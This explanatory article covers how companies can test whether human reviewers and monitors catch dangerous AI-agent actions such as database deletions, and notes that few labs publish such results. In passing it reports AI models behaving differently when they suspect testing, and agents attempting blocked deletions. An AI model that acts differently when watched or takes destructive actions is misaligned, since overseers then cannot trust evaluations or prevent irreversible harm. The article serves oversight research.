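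The objection is correct, and clean runs don't justify loosening control over actions of this kind. But the company can still test whether supervisors would stop a disaster before a real one happens, by staging 100 attempts to delete a database and counting how many the supervisors refuse. It can also test the agent by putting it in situations where deletion looks like the easy solution.

Staged cases show how the agent or the supervisor behaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises, and they cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Pistillo and colleagues add that both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so the results are probably better than real performance.

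To guard against severe and irreversible harm, the company should therefore rely first on restricted permissions and on backups that the agent can't reach, because neither depends on an estimated error rate. If the agent must be able to delete databases, a person should approve each deletion, no matter how many clean cases the log contains. The company should still plan for some bad requests to be approved, since reviewers who catch 60% of them let through the other 40%.

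Near misses reveal problems earlier than disasters do. If the log shows three blocked attempts to delete a database this month and none in the previous six months, the company should find out why without waiting for more data.

### Few organisations publish results

Apollo Research has tested the automated monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, write that nobody has yet run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Apollo has an interest in more testing, but the companies' statements support its point. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is a partial exception. The company reported a catch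 rate, but for paid testers rather than its own reviewers.

Research fills only part of the gap. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe existing work on human oversight as mostly either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial tasks. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studies AI in schools says people tend to assume oversight works instead of testing it. The final European standard may change this for high-risk systems if its clause on testing for automation bias requires real measurements.

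Until then, a buyer has to ask the supplier. A useful answer includes the catch rate and the false alarm rate, the number and kinds of planted errors, how common errors were in the test, who the reviewers were, and which version of the model they were checking. A supplier that can give only the share of outputs its reviewers approved has not measured whether they catch errors.
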